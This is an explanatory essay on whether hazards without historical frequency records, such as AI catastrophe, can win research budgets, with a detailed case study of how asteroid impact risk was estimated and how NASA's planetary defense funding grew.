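# Can hazards with no historical frequency record win research budgets? Asteroids, pandemics and AI compared

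## What is a frequency record, and why might a research budget depend on one?

Asteroid impacts, pandemics and disasters caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each kill huge numbers of people, and researchers ask governments for money to study all three. The evidence on how often they happen is very uneven. Asteroids have left craters, and astronomers can count those still in orbit. Written history records pandemics over many centuries, though the older records are patchy. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A 2022 US law ordered an assessment of such risks, which the research organisation RAND carried out. In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) could give the average time between asteroid impacts of a given size. They found strong evidence about natural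 pandemics but little about engineered ones, and called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

A frequency record is a set of past events, or of their physical traces, large enough to estimate how often a hazard strikes. With one, an analyst can describe a hazard as an insurer would, by its rate and expected loss. Actuarial legibility is the degree to which a hazard can be described this way. The expected annual loss is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. For example, a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people gives an expected annual loss of 100 deaths.

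That figure is an average, and in this example 99 years out of 100 bring no deaths. A very different hazard, with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 100 million people, has the same expected annual loss of 100 deaths, although no government would have such an event in its records.

### Four ways to obtain a probability

The simplest way to estimate how often a hazard strikes is to count past events. If it has struck three times in 300 years, the estimated rate is one in a hundred per year, provided that its causes have not changed. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed dozens of published estimates and found researchers counting past events for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and space weather. Short records can mislead. If asteroids of a certain size have a true chance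 of 0.004 per year of hitting the Earth, a century of data will most likely contain no impact (the chance of this is about 67 per cent), and counting alone will put the rate too low. Data on near misses help to correct this. Human records also cannot contain a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have been left to record it. Researchers call this gap the anthropic shadow.

When written history is too short, analysts extrapolate from a physical record. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the largest class of volcanic eruption, and Willis and colleagues give a yearly probability of 0.000067, or roughly one every 15,000 years. The 47 are a minimum, since erosion and burial destroy the evidence. A related method extrapolates from small events to large ones. If events killing at least 1,000 people come once a decade, and each tenfold rise in deaths makes them ten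 times rarer, an event killing at least a million comes once in 10,000 years. If each step makes events only five times rarer, it comes once in 1,250 years. The result depends heavily on a pattern fitted to the small events, and nobody can check whether that pattern holds for the largest ones.

A third way to estimate the probability of a disaster is to combine the probabilities of the failures that would lead to it. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the disaster to those failures. If several failures must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. If any one failure would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities and corrects for overlap. For example, if a laboratory has a 1-in-500 yearly chance of infecting a worker, and 1 in 10 such infections would spread outside,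 the yearly chance of an outbreak is 1 in 5,000. This method can produce a probability for something that has never happened, but it also lets small disagreements multiply. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, which differed by a factor of more than ten million even though both used the same simple model.

The last way is expert elicitation, asking specialists or trained forecasters for probabilities that data cannot supply. These estimates are often used in the other methods too. Yudkowsky (2008) points out that the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, widely regarded as the first major attempt at probabilistic risk assessment, used an elicitation procedure that was very prone to human error. One better procedure gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, but no such questions exist for an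 unprecedented catastrophe. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45 per cent relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Whether any such estimate for AI is defensible remains in dispute.

A frequency record makes an estimate easier to defend in public, but the estimate may still be poor. For existential hazards, Beard and colleagues rated simple extrapolation from historical data low on rigour and on its handling of uncertainty, partly because people who use it are tempted to treat the record as more objective than it is. They wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more.

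### Knight's distinction

The economist Frank Knight gave the standard account of why this treatment fails for some hazards in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Risk analysts now call the group a reference class, the set of past cases from which they estimate the probability of a new one. Insurers depend on reference classes to set premiums, because they cannot tell which house will burn but can predict the losses across many similar houses.

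In Knight's terms, small asteroids are close to pure risk, an AI catastrophe is close to pure uncertainty, and pandemics fall between them. Past outbreaks form a group, but air travel, large cities and genetic engineering make the next one unlike them. Knight thought even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped, so he did not treat the distinction as absolute.

People who borrow Knight's distinction tend to leave out his point that measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty make no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue. The person deciding estimates the odds and acts on that estimate as on any other probability. Knight had business decisions in mind, and a legislature has to justify itself to others in a way that a merchant does not. Still, his argument explains why an insurer needs a frequency record without establishing that a government needs one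 before it pays for research.

### How the United States makes a research budget

In the US federal government, an agency combines its units' budget requests and sends the result to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. This usually happens in September, 13 months before the money would become available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*. The budget office replies with its decisions, known as the passback. If the agency objects, the president or designated White House officials may settle the dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of the Office of Management and Budget in Budget Development*. The president then sends Congress a budget request, due in early February, which Congress may ignore.

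In Congress, an authorization law sets up a programme or permits it to continue, and may name a sum, but a separate appropriation law provides the money. Saturno and Lynch (2023), in *The Appropriations Process*, stress that an authorization by itself funds nothing, and that Congress need not appropriate money for everything it has authorized. A law can therefore order an agency to study a hazard without providing money for the study.

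Twelve subcommittees in each chamber of Congress write the appropriations bills, normally each under its own spending ceiling. NASA gets its money through the subcommittee for commerce, justice and science, while most medical research is funded through the one for labor, health and education. Asteroid surveys therefore compete for money with other science and with federal law enforcement. No one at this stage has the job of comparing asteroids with pandemics.

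Congress has passed all its regular appropriations bills before the deadline only four times since fiscal year 1977. In the meantime it passes continuing resolutions, which usually hold spending at the previous year's rate and forbid new programmes. This favours hazards that already have a budget line. Congress also passes supplemental appropriations for urgent and unanticipated needs such as natural disasters, usually without the normal committee drafting, and these favour hazards that have just struck. Neither helps research on a hazard that has never struck and that no agency yet studies. None of the steps that Saturno and Lynch describe requires an estimate of probability, though an agency may include one in its case for funding.

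### Two explanations of where the money goes

The legibility thesis holds that hazards win research money because, and to the extent that, their risk can be quantified. This is plausible because a budget is a choice between uses of the same money, and an expected annual loss puts unlike hazards in one unit. Officials can also use that figure to justify spending to an auditor or a sceptical voter, and to decide how much to spend. If research would halve the hazard in the earlier example, it would save 50 expected deaths a year, and a government that values each at $10 million could justify spending up to $500 million a year. Without a probability, officials cannot do this calculation, and a budget of $5 million is as defensible as one of $5 billion.

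Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate that put the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001 and 7 per cent. They warn that such a wide range may lead people to conclude that so little is known that policy can ignore the risk. They consider this a mistake, because an upper bound of 7 per cent a year is a reason to give the risk more attention. If officials do commonly reason this way, hazards without a frequency record start at a disadvantage whatever their true size.

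The institutional thesis is that agency interests, political champions, constituencies and events determine research funding, whether or not numbers are available. Its theory comes mainly from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) summarise his model as three largely separate streams: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have ready as solutions, and politics, meaning party control, interest groups and the national mood. When the streams meet, a window opens briefly for advocates to push through a proposal they favour.

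In this model, statistics are one of the ways a problem becomes visible. Kingdon called them indicators. He thought they were often too weak by themselves and that problems needed a push, for instance from a disaster, which could "simply bowl over everything standing in the way". He called such pushes focusing events. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, later narrowed the term so that researchers could measure it. In his 1997 definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that interest groups may mobilise after such events and often try to widen the issue or contain it.

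The word "potential" in the definition matters because many disasters change nothing. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings in the United States seldom change the law despite intense attention. DeLeo and colleagues report research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, while accumulated experience did. They also argue that COVID-19, though it killed millions, does not meet Birkland's definition because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. They note that many laws passed after a disaster simply send more money to existing institutions. This matters for research budgets because extra funding may be the easiest response for a legislature to agree on, and agencies already in the field are the most likely to receive it.

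### What would count as evidence

If the legibility thesis is right, spending should rise after a study raises the estimated risk and fall after better data lower it. Hazards with similar expected annual losses should receive similar sums, allowing for how much research could do about each. A hazard nobody can quantify should get little. If the institutional thesis is right, good estimates should go unused for years, until a disaster happens or a determined committee chair secures the money. A hazard with no record at all could also be well funded if an agency wants the work and someone powerful supports it.

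A disaster adds to the frequency record and draws attention to the hazard at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of the two led to a budget increase. Suppose the hazard that had struck three times in 300 years strikes again the next year. Its estimated annual rate rises from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. If the research budget then triples, the change in the estimate explains little of the increase, unless the event also showed that the damage would be far worse than anyone had thought.

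Research funding can also produce a frequency record. Telescope surveys cost money, and they are a large part of why researchers can state the asteroid risk precisely. We may be able to estimate a hazard's frequency today because someone paid to study it earlier, for reasons that had little to do with how often it occurs.

Arguments about numbers and budgets often conflate three claims: that a hazard needs a numerical estimate to get funding, that an estimate is enough to get it, and that estimates explain when funding arrives and how large it is. A single well-funded hazard without a credible estimate would refute the first claim, and a well-measured hazard that remained poorly funded would refute the second. The third is harder to test because it requires comparing budgets with estimates over many years, and it could hold as a tendency even if the first two were false.

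"Necessary" can also mean either that a hazard needs a frequency record or that it needs only some number, which experts could supply. Rowe and Beard observe that how precise a probability must be depends on its purpose. A cost-benefit calculation needs an accurate figure, but ranking two hazards needs only their order, and getting different groups to work together may need only an upper or lower bound that they all accept. AI safety research, which aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, cannot offer a frequency record, but it might still offer a number from experts.

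## How are asteroid impact rates and expected deaths calculated?

The expected annual loss from asteroids depends on the impact rate and the loss per impact. Researchers measure the rate using craters and telescope counts, but they have to model the loss because no large asteroid has hit a city in recorded history. The standard calculation took shape in the early 1990s. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a draft chapter for an academic book, sets it out step by step.

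### Counting craters and asteroids

Erosion has erased most of the Earth's older craters, so the best long record is on the Moon. Its dark lava plains, called maria, have accumulated craters for about 3 billion years. Researchers count the craters of each size in a given area and divide by the age of the surface, which they know from dated Moon rocks. They then correct for the Earth's larger size and stronger gravity to get the average rate at which objects of each size have hit the Earth.

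Telescopes provide a second record, which covers the near-Earth objects (NEOs) in orbit today. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's orbit. By the end of 1992 astronomers had catalogued 163 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. Morrison and colleagues considered the list complete only for asteroids at least 5 kilometres across. It included fewer than one in ten of the asteroids 1 kilometre across.

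Astronomers must estimate how many asteroids are missing from their catalogue to work out the total population. One method is to divide the number a survey found by its chance of detecting each one. If a survey finds 50 asteroids of a type it had a 10 per cent chance of spotting, there are probably about 500. Another method uses repeat sightings. If 60 of 100 detected asteroids of a given size were already in the catalogue, the catalogue was about 60 per cent complete for that size.

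Asteroid sizes are also uncertain because visible-light telescopes record brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), written by a team of specialists NASA appointed, started from an estimate of 1,227 asteroids above a standard brightness. Earlier researchers had taken that brightness to mean a diameter of 1 kilometre. The team assumed paler surfaces, and therefore smaller asteroids, which reduced the estimated number larger than 1 kilometre to 942.

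The size-frequency curve joins these counts by showing how many objects exceed each size. NASA's team used a simple power law:

N(>D) = 942 × D^(−2.354)

Here N is the number of near-Earth asteroids more than D kilometres in diameter. Halving D multiplies N by about five. The fit was rough, and one estimate based on craters was well below the telescope estimates at small sizes.

The last step is to convert the number of asteroids into an impact rate. About 21 per cent of these asteroids have orbits that pass within 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit, and each of those has a yearly chance of about 8.4 in a billion of hitting the Earth. For the 942 asteroids above 1 kilometre, the yearly rate is 942 × 0.21 × 8.4 in a billion, or one impact every 600,000 years, close to the team's summary figure of half a million years.

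### From size to energy to deaths

An asteroid's destructive power depends mainly on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. A rocky asteroid 1 kilometre across, with a density of 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre, has a mass of about 1.3 trillion kilograms. At a typical speed of 20 kilometres per second, it has about 62,000 megatons of kinetic energy, where one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. Mass rises with the cube of the diameter, so a 2-kilometre asteroid with the same density and speed has eight times as much energy, or about 500,000 megatons.

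The atmosphere stops most objects with energies below 10 megatons, or about 50 metres across. Morrison and colleagues estimated the blast damage from larger objects using the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia, which felled trees across about 100,000 hectares. The devastated area is proportional to the energy to the power of two-thirds. At the world's average density of one person per five hectares of land, the expected deaths from an impact on land are 2,000 × Y^(2/3), where Y is the energy in megatons. Tunguska-sized explosions would kill about 14,000 people on average, although most would occur over uninhabited places and kill nobody.

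In the largest impacts, the blast causes few of the deaths. The same formula gives 20 million blast deaths for a million-megaton impact on land, but Morrison and colleagues assumed that indirect effects would kill 1.5 billion people. Dust in the stratosphere would cool the surface by several degrees for months and ruin harvests, and few countries store enough food for a year. Morrison and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and set the threshold at 500,000 megatons. Based on lunar craters, impacts of at least that energy happen about once every 500,000 years.

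A person's yearly risk of dying in an impact is the 1 in 500,000 chance that one occurs multiplied by the 1 in 4 chance of being killed by it, or 1 in 2 million. In a world of 5.5 billion people, that is 2,750 expected deaths a year. Morrison and colleagues got 3,000 because they rounded the deaths per impact up to 1.5 billion. Their figures for all sizes were as follows.

| Diameter | Energy (megatons) | Expected deaths a year |
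|---|---|---|
| Under 50 m | Under 10 | Under 1 |
| 50–300 m | 10–2,000 | 20 |
| 300 m–2 km, on land | 2,000–500,000 | 30 |
| 300 m–2 km, in the ocean | 2,000–500,000 | 300 (very uncertain) |
| 2–4 km | 500,000–10 million | 3,000 |
| Over 4 km | Over 10 million | Under 300 |

Most of the expected deaths come from asteroids just above the threshold. An impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs would kill nearly everyone, but it is so rare that it adds only about 50 deaths a year to the average. Morrison and colleagues therefore wanted any survey to look for the largest objects first.

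One estimate that includes tsunamis puts a person's lifetime risk of dying from an impact at about 1 in 20,000. Chapman and Morrison published lifetime odds in *Nature* in 1994, but accounts of their paper disagree. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* has a table credited to the paper that gives 1 in 40,000 for an impact and 1 in 20,000 for an air crash. Ball wrote in *Beware bolts from the blue*, a newspaper report on the paper, that the two deaths were equally likely. The Planetary Society's own derivation of 1 in 40,000 assumes that a global catastrophe happens once every million years and kills a quarter of humanity, and that a person lives 100 years. An interval of 500,000 years would give 1 in 20,000.

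### How uncertain were the estimates?

NASA sponsored a workshop on the impact hazard at Snowmass, Colorado, in 1981, partly because of the new hypothesis that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Chapman and Morrison report in *Risk to Civilization* that some participants tentatively put the yearly chance of an impact destroying civilization at 1 in 100,000, but thought it could conceivably be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million. The workshop's report was never published, although its conclusions influenced most later work.

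Most of this uncertainty was about how large an impact had to be before harvests failed worldwide. Morrison and colleagues were surer of the average impact rate, which they believed was known to within a factor of two, and the rates they used in 1993 were close to those presented at Snowmass. Their threshold for worldwide crop failure, 500,000 megatons, could be ten times too high or too low. A tenfold change in energy changes an asteroid's diameter only about twofold, but smaller asteroids are much more common. The interval between global catastrophes could therefore be anything from 100,000 years to several million, and the lifetime risk anything from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

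They admitted that they could not prove the true threshold lay within this range, and defended the range as common sense. No one has seen how modern farming and trade would cope with such an impact, so they had to rely on climate models and their own judgement. The frequency record for asteroids therefore covers impacts but not the deaths they would cause, and the calculation needs both.

### How a survey lowers the remaining risk

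Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate its orbit and, if it will miss the Earth for the next century, rule it out as a cause of disaster during that time. This lowers the estimated risk without changing the asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth. The remaining risk, called the residual risk, comes from undiscovered objects. For each size, it equals the impact rate times the expected deaths per impact times the fraction still undiscovered.

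In 2003, a NASA team estimated the expected deaths from asteroids about 2 kilometres across. One hits the Earth roughly every 5.6 million years. The team assumed that the climate effects would kill 20 per cent of a world population of 6 billion, which averages out to about 210 deaths a year. It also expected surveys to have found 84 per cent of these asteroids by 2008, leaving an expected 34 deaths a year from the undiscovered 16 per cent.

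The 20 per cent comes from an assumed "kill curve", as the team called it, which replaced the single threshold of 1993. In the central version, climate effects kill nobody when the asteroid is smaller than about 1.6 kilometres. They kill 10 per cent of humanity at that size, and the share rises in steps to 90 per cent at 10 kilometres. To allow for error, the team moved the whole curve up and down by a factor of four in energy. Before any surveys, the expected deaths from climate effects were about 1,000 a year, with a range from 320 to 3,070.

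If an asteroid is on course for the Earth, a survey should give at least a decade's warning. Whether that warning saves lives depends on what people can do in that time. NASA changed the path of a small asteroid moon in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that there is currently no way to deflect an asteroid that threatens a city.

### The cost-benefit studies of 2003 and 2017

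In the early 2000s, NASA's Spaceguard goal was to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometre by the end of 2008. Progress was good, and in 2002 the agency asked a team whether to search for smaller objects too. The team compared the cost of different telescopes with the risk each would remove, and recommended cataloguing 90 per cent of potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. In 2016 NASA appointed a new team to repeat the analysis with better data. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization of NEOs* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017) again found that the benefits of such a survey would exceed its cost.

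| | 2003 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated objects over 1 km | About 1,100 | About 934 |
| Remaining risk without a new survey | About 300 casualties a year in 2008 | About 180 casualties a year in 2023 |
| Share from land impacts | 17% | About 5% |
| Share from tsunamis | 53% | About 1% |
| Share from global climate effects | 30% | About 95% |
| Remaining risk after a new survey | Under 30 casualties a year | Under 80 casualties a year |
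| Cost of the survey | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Time needed | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |

The 2003 total of 300 was the middle estimate in a range from 81 to 1,105. It included people in the path of a tsunami. NASA's team expected most of them to escape and counted them mainly as a stand-in for damaged property. Actual deaths might be only a tenth of the number counted.

Stokes and colleagues valued the remaining risk at about $757 million a year. If that value falls in proportion to casualties, cutting them from 180 to 80 is worth about $420 million a year, and even a $2 billion survey would repay its cost within five years of finishing. This calculation favors the survey because it includes the cost of the search but not the cost of a deflection mission or an evacuation.

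The estimated total fell between the two studies, and its makeup changed sharply. Expected tsunami casualties dropped from roughly 155 a year to about 2. Those from global climate effects roughly doubled, from about 90 to 170, even though astronomers had found many more of the large asteroids in the meantime. Stokes and colleagues attribute the changes to better damage models and a more complete count of asteroids, among other improvements.

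The 140-metre goal stayed in place as the risk estimates changed. In 2003, most of the risk it addressed came from tsunamis and regional damage. By 2017, those accounted for only about 10 of the 180 expected casualties a year, so most of the survey's benefit had to come from finding the remaining undiscovered large asteroids. The estimates clearly affected how specialists argued for the goal, but the goal itself depended on them less than the format of a cost-benefit study suggests.

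### Did the data come before the funding?

Scientists had a rough estimate of the impact rate before the large surveys began. Chapman (2002), in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, wrote that estimates of how often objects of each size hit the Earth had not changed significantly since a 1983 review. That knowledge also came from publicly funded research. Chapman and Morrison describe how scientists regarded impact craters as mainly a lunar curiosity until the mid-1960s, and how spacecraft sent to Mars, Mercury and the outer planets changed their minds. Governments had funded those missions to explore the solar system, and the data on the hazard to Earth were a by-product.

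Most of the later precision came from surveys. Astronomers knew of fewer than 20 near-Earth asteroids in the early 1970s. EarthSky (2025) quotes a European Space Agency (ESA) official who put the known total at 1,000 around the start of the century, 15,000 in 2016 and 30,000 in 2022, and attributes the growth to dedicated survey telescopes. ESA's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) gives a total of 40,792, including about 1,900 on the agency's list of objects that could hit Earth in the future.

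These discoveries also lowered the estimated number of near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre, which researchers had traditionally put at about 2,000. Yale announced that its researcher David Rabinowitz and his colleagues had used new survey data to cut the estimate to between 500 and 1,000, and specialists then argued over whether it was nearer 700 or 1,200. Little of that disagreement remained by 2025, when NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) listed 874 found and an estimated 50 still to find.

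The revisions were larger for smaller asteroids. The 2003 formula implies about 96,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres, while Stokes and colleagues estimated 25,000. Astronomers had found 11,373 of these by August 2025, a little under half of the lower estimate. Comets' estimated share of the impact risk fell even further, from about a quarter in 1993 to about 1 per cent in the NASA team's estimate ten years later.

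When the Spaceguard survey was still a proposal, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro argued that uncertainty about the asteroid hazard was a reason to fund research. They thought refining the estimates was well worth doing, partly because it was so cheap. They had a rough impact rate from the Moon's craters, but the precise figures in today's cost-benefit studies did not yet exist.

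## Did the numbers bring asteroid research its money?

By the early 1980s, scientists had a rough estimate of how often asteroids hit the Earth, and it has changed little since. NASA began its first sustained search for dangerous asteroids in 1998 and spent only about $3–5 million a year on it for the next 12 years. Spending rose from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, about 42-fold, and more than doubled again in 2024.

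The table below lists the main studies and goals alongside NASA's spending. The figures for 2009 to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), an analysis for the advocacy group The Planetary Society. The 2024 figure comes from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). All amounts are for US fiscal years, which begin the previous October, and are not adjusted for inflation.

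| Year | Studies and goals | NASA spending on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Snowmass workshop estimates the risk | No sustained search |
| 1992 | First NASA plan for a survey | No sustained search |
| 1998 | NASA commits to finding 90% of objects over 1 km | $3 million |
| 2003 | NASA team recommends a 140-metre goal | $3–5 million |
| 2005 | Congress makes 140 metres the legal target | About $4 million |
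| 2009 | – | $3.7 million |
| 2010 | National Research Council reviews how to meet the target | $5.8 million |
| 2012 | – | $20.4 million |
| 2014 | – | $40.5 million |
| 2017 | Second NASA team puts the remaining risk lower | $60 million |
| 2019 | – | $157 million |
| 2024 | – | $296.7 million |

The dates fit the legibility thesis poorly. A sustained search began seventeen years after the Snowmass workshop, and the first large budget request came seven years after the 2003 cost-benefit study. The estimated risk was falling by the time the money came.

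### A champion and a comet

Before the asteroid search had a budget, it had a supporter in Congress in George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who chaired the House science committee for many years. Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, credits Brown's leadership for Congress's first request, in 1991, that NASA study the impact hazard. Morrison was closely involved himself, having briefed members of Congress on the hazard in 1989 and chaired the NASA committee that answered the request with the 1992 Spaceguard report.

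Brown's committee argued in 1991 that the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth was extremely small, but the consequences would be extremely large, so it was prudent to assess the threat and prepare for it. This argument relies on expected loss, although the committee put no figure on either the chance or the consequences. The committee asked NASA for two studies, one on finding asteroids faster and one on deflecting or destroying them.

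Brown knew this was a hard case to make to politicians. At a hearing in 1993 he said that members new to the subject would tend to be sceptical, and admitted that "none of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid." Craters had given scientists a record of how often asteroids hit, but that record included no human deaths, so members of Congress who ignored the hazard did not have to face bereaved voters.

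In July 1994 the fragments of a comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, hit Jupiter and left damaged areas as large as the Earth. The collision drew attention to the hazard but added almost nothing to the frequency record for the Earth, because Jupiter is far more massive and attracts far more comets. Brown's committee then passed an amendment telling NASA to catalogue, within ten years and as far as practicable, every comet and asteroid over 1 kilometre that crosses the Earth's orbit. Congress responded to the collision with this instruction and a request for another study.

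Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, led that study. His committee's 1995 plan called for two dedicated telescopes and about $24 million over the first five years, then $3.5 million a year. NASA did not fund it in full. At a House hearing in May 1998, an agency official said that NASA had doubled the search budget to $3 million and that upgrades to existing telescopes could do the job without the new ones, according to *Asteroids*, a NASA memorandum on the hearing (Cherry, 1998). Before this, volunteers had done much of the searching, and one of the main projects, Spacewatch in Arizona, had received only about a quarter of its money from NASA and most of the rest from private donors.

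At that hearing, Clark Chapman, one of the scientists who had worked out the risk estimates, showed members a table in which an American had the same 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from an impact as in an airliner crash. One congressman repeated the comparison. Chapman also told the members that all natural hazards combined killed only about ten times as many people as impacts would on average.

The members' own arguments about money compared the asteroid search with programmes they thought less worthwhile. The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that NASA could find $50 million for a project of the vice president's that would transmit pictures of the Earth, but could not find a few million for asteroids. He also suggested that some of the $1.4 billion budgeted for Mission to Planet Earth, NASA's programme for observing the Earth, might do more good in the asteroid search.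 A physicist from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told members that the budget was at least a third too small to complete the search.

A calculation based on expected deaths would have supported a much larger budget. Morrison and colleagues had estimated about 3,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. The United States has roughly 5 per cent of the world's people, so its share was about 150. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected annual loss to Americans was $1.5 billion. A search that gave enough warning to prevent 1 in 100 of those deaths would have been worth $15 million a year, five times what NASA was spending. Cherry does not record anyone making such a calculation.

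### Did weapons scientists help?

Some asteroid scientists found allies in defence. Mellor (2007), in *Colliding Worlds*, argued that they presented the impact hazard as a story of rescue by technology, and that this drew them towards weapons scientists, who could provide the technology. The congressional record has several examples. Brown's committee asked about destroying asteroids in its first request. In 1998 Chapman told members that a rocket carrying "powerful bombs" could nudge an asteroid off course, and one of the other witnesses came from a weapons laboratory.

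It is harder to show that this alliance brought in much money. The government cancelled Clementine II, a joint mission of NASA and the Defense Department, before the 1998 hearing, and NASA's search budget stayed below $6 million until 2011. The military mainly contributed equipment to the search. An Air Force general told a House hearing in 2002 that NASA was already using military telescopes to search for asteroids, and that new surveillance technology could also help. Mellor's argument is about why scientists described the hazard as they did. It supports the institutional thesis only to the extent that this description won them support that the estimates alone would not have.

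### A legal target without money

In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects over 140 metres by 2020. The House Committee on Science's report on the original bill, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), contains almost no risk estimates, though the case for this law is where they should appear if they drove asteroid policy anywhere. The committee gave no impact odds or expected deaths. It called near-Earth objects "a serious and credible threat" and cited recent press accounts of asteroids passing close to the Earth.

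Rohrabacher, who introduced the bill, relied on a single asteroid, now called Apophis, which astronomers had discovered the previous December. He told the committee that it would pass within a tenth of the Moon's distance from Earth in 2029, and that an asteroid of its size could flatten an area as big as Texas. He also called asteroids "orbiting mines" of metals that could be used to build large structures in space. The committee's chairman described the bill as a last-minute addition to a meeting about other legislation. Members approved the bill by voice vote, without amendment.

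The committee did have scientific evidence from an earlier hearing, in October 2002, which it summarised. Morrison testified that objects of about 1 kilometre could disturb the world's climate, and that those of 200–300 metres posed the greatest tsunami danger. Both points concern how much harm an impact would do, not how often one happens. NASA's head of space science, Edward Weiler, thought it premature to extend the search to smaller objects. He did not dispute the risk, but said that if others extended the search from the ground, NASA should play no part, because it was primarily an agency for space missions.

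The estimates probably did affect the target. The House bill covered objects of 100 metres or more, but the final law set the limit at 140 metres, the size that NASA's 2003 team had recommended. Congress also needed the population estimates described in the previous section to set a goal of 90 per cent, because without a total it could not have said when NASA had found enough. The House Committee on Science wrote that NASA should measure its progress against "statistically predicted populations". The earlier goal for objects over 1 kilometre also required an estimate of the total.

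The House bill would have authorized $20 million for each of two years. According to Dreier, the law as passed specified no funding for the new task. For the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff. By January 2019, almost two years before the deadline, astronomers had found about 40 per cent of the objects.

### Astronauts, a laboratory and a telescope

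Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, looked for a political explanation of why the asteroid search was eventually funded, since the case for it was the same in 2010 as in 2005. He compared NASA's budget requests with the events and laws of the same years.

The first large increase came early in 2010, when the White House requested $20.8 million for fiscal 2011, more than five times its previous request. A few months earlier, a committee reviewing human spaceflight had called NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon unsustainable and suggested visiting a near-Earth asteroid, among other options. In the 2011 request, the White House cancelled the Moon programme and justified the larger asteroid search partly by saying that asteroids "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". NASA spent only $7.8 million in fiscal 2011 but received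 $20.4 million in 2012.

The next increase followed the same pattern. In its 2014 budget request, NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid. It asked to double the search budget to about $40 million and told Congress that the extra observations would support the mission.

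In February 2013, a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its request for the 2014 increase by then, though the explosion may have made it easier for Congress to approve the full amount. The following year's request is a better test of the explosion's effect, because officials prepared it with Chelyabinsk fresh in mind. They asked for $40 million, almost exactly the same as before.

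Chelyabinsk may have mattered more for NASA's organisation. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022), published by NASA, dates the agency's formal responsibility for planetary defense to 2016 and connects it with growing concern after the explosion. By 2019 the work also had its own budget line.

The third increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that crashed into a small asteroid moon in 2022. Congress funded it in 2017 and 2018, before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland managed the project. The laboratory was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission of its own to follow. DART accounted for about $92 million of the $107 million rise in total planetary defense spending between 2016 and 2019.

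NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find asteroids by their heat, was harder to fund. Its scientists entered an earlier version in NASA's competition for planetary science missions several times, but NASA never chose it. The telescope's main purpose was to find hazards, which put it at a disadvantage against missions designed purely for science. It moved ahead only after planetary defense had its own budget line and the telescope no longer had to compete with science missions. In 2024 NASA spent $296.7 million on planetary defense, including $255.7 million on NEO Surveyor.

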